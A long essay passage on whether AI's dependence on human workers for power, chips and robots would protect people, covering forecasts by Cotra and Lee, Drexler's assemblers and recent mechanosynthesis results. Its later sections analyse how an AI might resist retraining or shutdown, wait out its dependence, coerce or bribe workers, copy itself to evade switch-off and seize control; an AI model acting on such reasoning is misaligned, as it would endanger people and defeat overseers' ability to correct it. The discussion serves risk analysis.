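Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ partly because they disagree about how fast superintelligent systems could discover new technology. Cotra's forecast includes the chance that such systems skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines. She also assumes that AI will become far more intelligent while companies automate its production, so smarter AI and more robots arrive together. Lee reasons mainly from self-driving cars and delivery robots, which people developed with much weaker AI. These examples may be a poor guide if AI does most of the engineering.

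Lee now gives self-sufficient AI an 80 to 90% chance of arriving eventually. This is hard to reconcile with his 2014 argument, because if the chain of robots were truly endless, self-sufficient AI would almost certainly never arrive. He still expects machines to depend on people for a long time, but repair costs, durability and scale are better reasons for this than the regress, though engineering can gradually weaken them.

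### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Dependence could fade gradually, so Cotra's later post sets out three thresholds for any sector of the economy. Each is based on what would happen to the sector's output if its people, or its machines, suddenly stopped working.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. Farming is far from adequacy. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their output without machinery, but all of it without people, because nobody would drive the tractors.

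It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, though people may still be better at many of the tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

She applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole production stack. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and will pass the other two thresholds within a few years. Production would follow, which would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

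Machines would stop depending on people once they could make enough AI hardware on their own to keep running, provided they could sustain that production. Suppose chip plants make ten million accelerators a year with people and 200,000 without them. That 98% drop would be a disaster for any company, but if each chip works for five years, the machines could still keep a million of them running. The AI population would shrink and then hold steady.

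The proviso matters because a sector can keep producing for a while from old equipment and stored supplies. Machines that made 200,000 chips a year but couldn't replace their own worn-out robots would pass Cotra's test for adequacy at first and fail it later. In the upkeep calculation, this means the whole set of machines has to replace itself with labour to spare. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI is stricter still, because it also requires growth.

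AI doesn't need to reach parity or supremacy to do without people. At parity, a sector would lose more output without its AI than without its people. It can't lose more than all its output, so it must still produce something without people, which means it has already reached adequacy. Cotra places supremacy in AI production "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". She writes that by then people would be worse than useless for any physical goal that an outside observer could check, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft.

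AI could thus stop needing people while people were still doing most of the work, and doing it better than machines. A factory owner would have no reason to replace them. Cotra similarly argues that nobody will notice when AI first becomes adequate at research, because nobody would hand the work over to a system that could only just do it.

### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would want to see over the next two or three years. Their answers overlap a good deal, but Lee considers humanoids especially important and Cotra doesn't.

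| What might happen | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The number of humanoids rises very quickly, even if they aren't very good | Lee would think he was wrong |
| Humanoids become more capable, cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects | Lee would move his forecast earlier |
| Robotics improves quickly but companies make few humanoids | Lee would expect people to remain essential |
| AI for general-purpose robots stops improving | Cotra would move her forecast for robots later |
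| Robots of any kind fail to take over more of AI production | Cotra would think progress was slower than she expected |

Cotra would also like to see two graphs, one of how robotic hands are improving and one of how many humanoids factories make. She wants to know why good hands don't exist yet. If somebody could build an excellent one today for $100 million, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls with experience. If nobody could build one at any price, she would have more reason to take the physical limits seriously.

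Lee should already be a little worried by his own first sign, because shipments nearly quadrupled in a year and he said that even mediocre robots would count. But he also spoke of humanoids that companies could drop into a growing share of jobs, and a robot that performs a tea ceremony at a theme park doesn't replace a technician. The factory trials that Counterpoint expects to expand in the first half of 2027 will be much better evidence.

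Cotra's view that automation of any kind matters has some support. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that North American companies in semiconductors, electronics and photonics ordered nearly twice as many robots in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. The figure covers only one quarter and only North America, while most advanced chips come from Taiwan. It is also consistent with Lee's view that fixed robots will spread and people will keep tending them.

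A direct test would be to keep everyone out of a mine, a power station or a chip plant for a month and record how often somebody had to go back in, and why. The results would be better evidence about the last 1% than the number of robots shipped.

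## Could nanotechnology or synthetic biology supply a machine cell?

In 2014, Lee allowed for two breakthroughs, one in robotics and one in nanotechnology. The one in nanotechnology would answer his argument more directly. A microscopic machine that copied itself from common elements, such as carbon and hydrogen, would be the simple building block that he says machines lack. It could work without humanoid hands, and perhaps without most of today's mines and chip plants.

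Repair would hardly matter either. If such a machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself and lasted a day, replacement would add only about 0.01 to its upkeep ratio, so the population could abandon broken machines. Bacteria live this way, but they don't make anything that today's AI could run on. A machine cell would have to copy itself and also make what an AI needs.

### Drexler's assembler

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a *molecular assembler* in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, it looks like a box with a stubby arm about 100 atoms long. A molecule with a series of bumps holds the instructions, like punched paper tape, and a device reads the bumps and moves the arm accordingly. Conveyors bring in other molecules, some for energy and some as building material. The arm moves each piece into place, and a chemical reaction bonds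 it to the unfinished structure.

The tape also describes the assembler, the reader and the tape itself, so the machine can reproduce much as von Neumann's does. Drexler estimated that a full replicator, with several arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into more than 68 billion, and in less than a day the machines would weigh a ton.

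Drexler imagined all this happening in a bottle of chemicals, which he acknowledged would soon run out. Outside the bottle, the machines would have to collect their own material. A cubic metre of air holds only about 0.2 grams of carbon, so building a ton of carbon machines would take all the carbon in about five million cubic metres. A sceptical forum post, *grey goo is unlikely*, adds that machines made largely of something rare would struggle to find more of it. Algae and bacteria often have this trouble with iron.

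Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* described a factory that could fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those parts into bigger ones, until the factory had built something a person could hold. It could also build another factory like itself. Drexler expected these factories to be extremely productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can work a million times as fast.

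The design also addresses closure. Freitas and Merkle include an argument that a chip plant can't manufacture itself, whereas a practical assembler would have to be made of materials it can handle. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a desktop factory would still take in simple hydrocarbons, such as propane, and perhaps traces of other elements. It would also need electricity and cooling. A gas supply and a power station would replace thousands of suppliers, but something would have to maintain both.

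### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, didn't think assemblers were possible. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need a "finger" for every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction. But fingers are made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off in the right place.

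Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and Smalley answered it. Baum (2003) introduces the full exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without them, and that an assembler would similarly position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours.

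Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that the known enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He also asked how an assembler that did contain enzymes would detect that one was damaged and needed replacing, which is Lee's question about robots applied at the scale of molecules.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or water. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and spare capacity would cover for failed components, as in an ordinary factory. Holding molecules in position would also prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or build something else.

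Smalley thought this overlooked the chemistry. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

Neither Drexler nor Smalley had the experiments to settle their dispute over molecular assemblers. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things precisely, but only from a narrow range of materials. Chemists can grow silicon and diamond from vapour, but they don't control where each molecule lands. Drexler needed to combine the ribosome's precision with materials such as silicon and diamond. Smalley had good reasons to think this would be hard, but he hadn't shown it was impossible.

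Drexler later played down self-replication. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that fear of runaway replicators ("grey goo") had held back serious discussion. He and Chris Phoenix had argued that using machines that don't copy themselves would make molecular manufacturing simpler and more efficient. This doesn't weaken the case against Lee, because the machines only have to reach closure as a group.

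*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, took neither side. Its committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but described tools that nobody could yet build. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which reached orbit 54 years later, and to then-current studies of space elevators, which have still not been built. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

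### Twenty years of trying to place two atoms

Freitas and Merkle had already started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build such a factory from diamond-like materials, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, tells the story.

The collaboration began with a modest task, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and pulling the tool away. It immediately ran into Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. The tool has to bond to the carbon pair to carry it, and in the simulations the pair tended to stay on the tool. With the better of two designs, the placement failed four times out of five, although a later simulation found it reliable.

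Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. After ten months, the team had only a few poor images of the diamond surface, so it couldn't have told whether a placement had worked. It switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and managed to flip a mechanical switch on that surface. titotal wrote in 2023 that placing "one measly dimer" (a pair of atoms) had turned out to be too hard.

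It no longer is, at least on silicon. Freitas and Merkle now publish with CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues introduced the company's method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. CBN reverses this arrangement by using tall molecules on a surface as the tips and a flat silicon chip above them as the building site. Each molecule can both image the chip and deliver atoms to it.

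Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots. They covered the chip with hydrogen, which made it unreactive, then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon. They positioned a molecule with an exposed carbon pair under the gap this left and moved the chip towards it in steps of less than half the pair's length. The pair bonded to the silicon and usually stayed there when they pulled the chip back.

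This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They put nine pairs in an X, and joined a second pair to one already in place to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four placements, each with a success rate between 84% and 97%, so the chance of getting all four right in a row was about 70%.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, show that the result depends heavily on the surface and the design of the molecule. On bare silicon, with no hydrogen, the same kind of molecule left its carbon pair behind only 54% of the time. In many other cases, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. When they redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom, it pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

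Smalley was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong product, but a designer can change the conditions until it gives the right one, as Drexler argued. The list of reliable reactions is still short but growing.

A replicator is a very long way from this. At a 93% success rate per placement, the chance of 100 successful placements in a row is about one in 1,400, and Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms. Even at one carbon pair a second, placing them all would take about 16 years. The experiments on hydrogen-covered silicon were also done at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each molecule delivered only one pair.

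A replicator might not need to place atoms perfectly if it could find and fix its mistakes, as cells do when they copy DNA. Blue and colleagues took a small step towards this by removing stray silicon atoms left on the surface by an earlier operation. But none of these structures is a moving part, let alone an arm that could place more atoms.

### How quickly could a superintelligence get there?

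titotal guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if they were possible at all. CBN's results make that look somewhat pessimistic. On the other hand, optimists have done badly here. titotal points out that Drexler was suggesting 2015 in the mid-1990s, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, guessed in 1999 that it would happen by 2010.

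Yudkowsky still thinks a superintelligence could build microscopic machines much better than bacteria, partly because they could be stronger. A protein is a long chain held in its folded shape mostly by weak forces, while diamond has strong bonds running in every direction. Because a material fails at its weakest links, he argues that flesh is weak because of how evolution builds it, and that nothing in physics requires living machinery to be soft.

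He also explains why evolution wouldn't have found stronger designs. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so freely turning wheels are very rare in nature, although bacteria do have them. An engineer can design both parts at once.

Critics of the comparison replied that diamond is hard but brittle, and that bone often resists cracking better. One physicist expected the best carbon composites to beat the strongest natural materials by less than a factor of ten, far less than the difference between individual bonds suggests. Yudkowsky conceded that brittleness might make diamond a poor illustration.

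His general point still holds, because evolution has clearly not tried every possible machine. But strength was never the main obstacle. Diamond is already strong, and Moriarty's team still couldn't see what they were doing to the surface. We could show that a better machine is possible and still know little about how long it would take to find a way to make one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put the question of speed to titotal directly. He agreed that ordinary human research would probably be slow, but he wanted to know what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. Their answers show where they differ:

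| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Could a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material exist? | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Could one made of any material exist, and outdo living things? | 95% | above 95%, but perhaps not by much |
| Would a million superintelligences build one in a few years? | about 50% | probably not |

Both called these numbers guesses. They agree that some such machine is possible and disagree mainly about experiments. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck, because people in a laboratory work at human speed and an automated laboratory would take people years to build. Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligent systems with a cooperative human workforce could build one in a year or two.

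CBN's results support titotal's view that experiments are needed. Calculations suggested that the carbon pair's bond to the molecule was slightly stronger than its new bond to the silicon, which would make the transfer more likely to fail. In practice, the pair usually stayed on the silicon. A superintelligence would do better calculations, but it would still have to check them against real surfaces. But it could run many microscopes at once and repeat the same operation without tiring, so human laboratories may be a poor guide to its speed.

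Cotra and Lee disagree along similar lines. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability that superintelligence would lead to tiny self-copying machines. She suggests that a partly biological version might arrive before robots can run the whole AI production stack. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but that it might take an entirely new kind of technology and decades of work. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

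Cotra's position seems reasonable. Physics allows self-copying machines, since bacteria exist, and nobody has experience of research by systems far cleverer than people. That is a reason to be uncertain, but not to expect such machines soon.

### Nanotechnology as the last stage of industrial growth

In Forethought's account of an industrial explosion, nanotechnology comes last, after AI systems have directed human workers and then run factories full of robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to shrink because small things are faster to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so can take in material faster. A cube a thousandth of a millimetre across has a million times as much surface area per unit of volume as a cube a metre across.

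Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. They note that some bacteria double within hours, but think anything so simple might be unable to work up to building complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. They therefore treat days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines that could rebuild a modern economy.

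Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't build infrastructure such as power stations. So the comparison shows only that complicated bodies can multiply quickly when they are well fed. Machines would also need to do more than copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines could have something like instincts that make them stop copying themselves and start building larger machines, or that they could take instructions from an AI.

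In this order of events, nanotechnology would arrive too late to matter for Lee's argument, because the robot factories of the previous stage could already maintain themselves. It would matter only if it arrived while people were still doing the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar mention that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology this early, without an industrial explosion first.

### Starting from living cells

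Biology offers a head start because its machines already copy themselves. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that engineers would probably reach his factories by first building molecular machines that work in liquid, then using those to build tools that give them more control. But titotal doubts that this would help with the later steps, since a wobbly biological arm would position a sticky tool less accurately than a good microscope would.

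AI has made designing biological parts much easier. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published enzymes, designed from scratch with the help of AI, that carry out a reaction in several steps. The same year, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used an AI model to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked.

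That genome has only about 5,000 letters, a hundredth as many as the minimal cell's. A virus also uses its host's ribosomes to make its proteins. Writing a genome for a cell that feeds itself would be much harder, especially while biologists still don't know what some of the minimal cell's genes do. The 2026 computer simulation of a minimal cell's whole life cycle should make it easier to test ideas before building anything.

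Another group in Cambridge, England, rewrote the entire genome of *E. coli* in 2025 so that it used only 57 of the 64 three-letter words. The spare words could eventually stand for amino acids that natural proteins don't contain. The National Research Council described early work of this kind in 2006, along with enzymes that survive high temperatures and pressures. So Smalley's limits on what biology can make are not completely fixed, although adding a new amino acid is a much smaller step than getting cells to make steel.

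Researchers also try to build cells from separate parts by putting purified ribosomes, enzymes and DNA inside tiny fatty bubbles. The ribosomes usually come from bacteria. A ribosome will assemble itself in a test tube, as the National Research Council pointed out, but its proteins still have to come from other ribosomes. Anyone building a cell therefore has to take the first ribosomes from a living thing or make all their parts chemically.

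This matters a great deal to a biologist studying how life began, but it hardly affects Lee's argument. An AI trying to do without people could freely use living cells, because bacteria don't need people. It would have to give new abilities to cells that already copy themselves, rather than invent self-copying. The cells would also have to live without the rich broth that the minimal cell needs, either outdoors or in tanks that machines could look after.

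### Repairing the chips or replacing them

Microscopic machines seem unlikely to repair an AI accelerator in place. The transistors lie under layers of wiring and packaging, and a machine would have to find the fault, reach it without damaging anything else, and rebuild it from the right materials. Bacteria couldn't do this, since they can't make silicon crystals or copper wire. It would be easier to make a new chip, as a cell makes a new enzyme to replace a damaged one.

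Drexler's factories could do that if they worked, since he expected them to make semiconductors and metals as well as diamond. Cowie and colleagues also mention molecular electronics and silicon-based quantum devices as uses for their method. Even a much less capable factory would help if it could make bearings, sensors and simple chips from common elements. These are the "vitamin parts" that are hardest for robot industries to make, and ordinary robots could do the rest.

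Living cells would more probably have to replace the hardware. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could redesign algae, which are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves, to build new hardware for it. Smalley thought that chemistry in water couldn't produce much beyond "the meat and bone of biology", but the human brain is made of that material and runs on about 20 watts. Biology can therefore build a powerful computer, though nobody knows how to run an existing AI model on a biological computer.

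Storing the model would be much easier than running it. A model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take four trillion letters of DNA, about as many as in 870,000 *E. coli* genomes. That many bacteria weigh roughly a millionth of a gram. But nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire, whereas a transistor switches in less than a billionth, so the AI would need a design that did vastly more work in parallel. It might have to train a new model for the new hardware instead of moving the old one.

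During that work, the AI would still be running on ordinary chips. Some of those might last ten years or more, which could be long enough for a superintelligence that had already solved most of the problems. But the electricity would probably fail within hours or days if people disappeared. So the AI could not do without people until the new machines were either supplying the power or running the AI themselves.

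## Does dependence protect people?

Until machines can replace human workers, a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and eventually its chips. Lee's argument is reassuring only if this dependence would lead the machine to leave people alone. It might not, because needing something doesn't always mean treating it well. Farmers need cattle, so they keep cattle from dying out, but they still slaughter individual animals.

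### Why an AI might spare people

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if everyone "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Heninger replies in a post for AI Impacts that both sides can lose a conflict, so an AI that defeated people wouldn't necessarily win. If the people who run the grid and make the chips all died, the AI would stop running too, so Heninger compares killing them to murder-suicide.

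A superintelligence might be able to do all of these people's jobs, but Heninger argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still have to learn a skilled job. An AI that killed everyone before testing its entire supply chain would be risking its future on skills it had never used. The tests would also be hard to hide, because it is much easier to tell whether a superintelligence is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals, which may be very difficult.

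In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its climate or habitat. They think none of these applies to current AI. For example, AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its resources.

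They argue that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, which is as fundamental to AI's existence "as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". They expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. People would become superfluous only if machines took over the whole AI production stack. That would take many steps, and people could intervene at each one.

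People can't live without plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests and driven hundreds of plant species to extinction. They grow the plants they need in rows and decide which ones reproduce. Similarly, an AI that depended on people would have a reason to secure its supply of workers, but that alone wouldn't give it a reason to leave people free or to keep all of them alive.

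### How the gamble compares with the alternative

A reader of Heninger's post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complained that Heninger hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI with a stock of spare chips wouldn't need a working chip plant on the first day, only good reason to think it could have one before the spares ran out.

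An AI might also risk killing people if leaving them alone were riskier. Suppose it wants to finish a project that will take centuries. It has a 90% chance of lasting long enough if it leaves people alone, and a 60% chance if it kills them and relies on its untested robots, so it does better to leave them alone. But if people become worried and have a 50% chance of shutting it down for good, killing them becomes the better bet, even though the robots are no more capable than before. Dependence therefore protects people most when the AI has little to fear from them.

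In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that if people found a superintelligence extremely valuable, they would have no reason to threaten its existence, and it would have no need to kill them. The danger would arise only if the superintelligence stopped being economically valuable.

However, people can threaten an AI's goals without wanting to get rid of AI. Companies retrain their models and replace them with newer ones because AI is valuable and they want to improve it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list survival, resources and keeping its present goals among the things that would help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI that expected its company to retrain it next year might therefore want to act before then, however profitable it was.

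### Waiting until people are unnecessary

An AI that isn't in a hurry has the simpler option of waiting. Because Uber relied on human drivers, it spent years trying to develop cars that wouldn't need them, and most drivers kept working for Uber in the meantime. Similarly, dependence might protect people only until AI no longer needs them, which would be within about ten years on Cotra's forecast and much later on Lee's.

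The AI might not have to do anything to hasten the date when it no longer needs people. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* points out that AI companies have their own motive to train AI in the skills that run the economy, since they can then outcompete the people who now provide those services. Forethought argues that, other things equal, faster industrial growth would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure.

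Waiting also weakens Heninger's point about visible tests. A chipmaker that automates a plant to save money finds out whether machines can run it, and may well announce the result, so everyone can see the test without having a reason to be alarmed. Heninger does warn that people might themselves ask an AI to show that it could recreate itself, perhaps by designing self-copying spacecraft, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. Keeping everyone out of a chip plant for a month would be a milder version of the same thing, because the test would also be practice for operating without people.

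Richards and colleagues reply that the wait will be long and that people will have many chances to change course. They expect robotics to keep lagging behind AI, because software improves and spreads much faster than hardware, and so far they have been right. But those chances help only if somebody is in a position to take them, and no single person will decide whether to automate the whole economy. Thousands of managers will each decide whether to automate a particular job, and most will have good reasons to go ahead.

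The last chance to act might also be hard to recognise. Cotra expects a period in which many robots are at work, people still do scattered tasks throughout the AI production stack, and nobody is sure whether the machines could keep running without them. A government that planned to act just before AI became self-sufficient could easily act too late. Cotra argues against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place. She also suggests asking how an AI with harmful goals would try to become self-sufficient, so that people know what warning signs to look for.

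### Power over people who are still alive

Cotra warns that an AI that needs workers could still control them. She adds that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems lack.

Heninger replies that this would require the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills. These people live all over the world and probably hold very different political views, so persuading them all would be much harder than persuading a small group the AI had chosen.

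An AI that depended on human maintenance would have to persuade workers only if they found a reason to stop, because they already do the work. A technician who replaces a server in Virginia or adjusts a machine in Taiwan does it for a wage, and doesn't have to approve of the AI or even know what it is doing. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* sarcastically questions why a superintelligence would want to get rid of such cheap and willing servants, when people already toil to build server farms, expand power supplies and mine rare earths for AI.

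Richards and colleagues accept that an AI might manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it. They propose investing in education and software that help people resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That would be worth doing anyway, but it would do little to stop an AI from recruiting people with ordinary job offers, which need not contain anything false.

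A machine that depended on people could also coerce them. Slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and responded with violence and laws against escape. Enslaved people resisted by working slowly, running away and rebelling, so their owners' dependence gave them some power, but it didn't give them safety or freedom. When Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI directs workers through cameras and earpieces, Lee said he didn't think people would put up with it, then added that he hoped they wouldn't.

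### When a few thousand workers would be enough

Workers' power depends on how many of them the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population. If each worker needed ten other people to provide food, housing and medical care, the total would be 550 million, or about 7%. So even now, an AI that cared only about its own upkeep would have a direct reason to preserve only a small minority of people. It couldn't easily kill the rest without wrecking the economy that the minority relies on, but this would become easier as machines took over more of the work.

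In her debate with Lee, Cotra said the number of people AI needs, whether a million or 1,000, matters a great deal for judging the risk. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she argued, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain an AI takeover. Buying loyalty would also cost less. Paying 50 million people $1 million a year each would cost $50 trillion a year, a large part of the world's output, while paying 1,000 people that much would cost $1 billion, which many companies could afford.

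The number of people who *could* do the work is just as important. If an AI needed 1,000 people with no special training, it could choose from billions and easily replace anyone who refused. If it needed 1,000 engineers whose knowledge nobody had written down, a few dozen of them might stop a chip plant by refusing to work. The tacit knowledge Lee describes therefore protects people more than sheer numbers do. It also gives an AI a strong reason to learn from those engineers first.

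The same issue arises when people control the AI. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that companies, governments and armies fail today if enough of their people walk out. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do, but a fully automated army would remove that limit. Ordinary people could lose an important source of power long before AI became self-sufficient, and without any AI turning against them.

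### AIs that don't plan to survive

Everything so far assumes that the AI wants to survive. Heninger thinks this is a fair assumption in the argument about extinction. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care about survival, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, and so less reason to kill everyone.

This covers the two clearest cases but not those in between. An AI might have a goal it could complete in a month and not care what happened afterwards. If people stood in the way, the collapse of the power grid the following month wouldn't deter it from killing them. Heninger allows for something like this, noting that some people kill others and then themselves, and that the possibility deserves attention even if it seems less worrying than an AI that kills to gain power.

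An AI could also be wrong about what it can do. A superintelligence should be a good judge of its own abilities, but a weaker system might be able to cause a catastrophe without understanding how much it relied on the people it killed. Lee's argument may be entirely correct about what would happen to such a machine, but it protects people only if the machine has reached the same conclusion.

### More than one AI

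Companies already run many AI systems, and most of them share the same power grids and chip plants. If one system killed the workers who maintain this infrastructure, the others would eventually stop too, so they would have a reason to prevent it even if they cared nothing for people. A world with a single AI would lack this advantage because nothing else of comparable ability could intervene.

But with more AIs, it also becomes more likely that at least one is reckless. Suppose there are 100, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing and able to cause a catastrophe without regard for its own survival. The chance that at least one would be is about 63%. The others would have to notice and stop it in time.

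Rivalry could also make waiting more dangerous for an AI. If it expects a rival with different goals to take control first, waiting is no longer a safe alternative to acting early, just as when people might shut it down. The AIs' shared interest in keeping human workers alive would also disappear once all of them could do without those workers. The AIs might still disagree about what to do with people, but none would need to protect people to survive.

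### Can planning remove a physical shortage?

Swoboda and colleagues examine the Noema essay as part of what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was not to build one, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the threat and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument as follows:

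1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they fully automate the economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they can still shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
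4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

They find only the first checkpoint promising. Stopping there requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and to cooperate so that nobody builds it. Both are doubtful, because new models have shown abilities their developers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

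They argue that the later checkpoints underestimate a superintelligence, which would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. It could make money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive messages and false identities, and break into computer systems. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, making it hard to switch off.

This is a convincing reply to the idea that an AI would need people's permission, but a much less convincing one to Lee's argument that it would need their work. An AI with money can buy a transformer only if somebody makes transformers, and it can persuade people only if they are alive. If it controls a pump's software, it can switch the pump on but not replace a worn seal. Copies in many places protect an AI against a fire or a shutdown order, but every copy still needs electricity and working chips. So most of the abilities that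 Swoboda and colleagues describe would help an AI use human workers rather than do without them.

Robots have a similar limit. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even an AI with perfect simulations and the best possible learning method couldn't make existing robots do everything people do. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, could carry only 4 kilograms. No amount of planning would let the Shadow hand carry a 15-kilogram part, although a good planner might split the part into lighter pieces or use a hoist.

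Planning can make a shortage smaller and end it sooner. A superintelligence could run more copies of itself on each chip, predict which parts were about to fail, and design better robot hands. But somebody or something would still have to build those hands. Swoboda and colleagues are therefore right that a superintelligence could probably gain control despite its dependence, but they don't show that it could safely kill the people it depended on.

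### Would people be worth keeping?

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to many reasons for hoping that a superintelligence would benefit people. Two of their main replies are that a superintelligence could nearly always find something more efficient than a person for any job, and that it probably wouldn't care about people even slightly. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI uses up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and humanity dies out as a result.

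A rough calculation illustrates the efficiency argument. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm on that land, producing an average of 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts, enough to run 40 robots that each used half a kilowatt. Using the land to feed a person would be more efficient only if that person were more useful than all 40 robots. Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one will trade when it could simply take the land.

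The calculation assumes that working robots exist. While good robots are scarce, a chip engineer is worth far more to an AI than a field of solar panels that nobody can connect. The efficiency argument is therefore compatible with Lee's view of the near future, but it explains why the protection he describes would end once an AI no longer needed people, and why the AI wouldn't keep them around out of habit.

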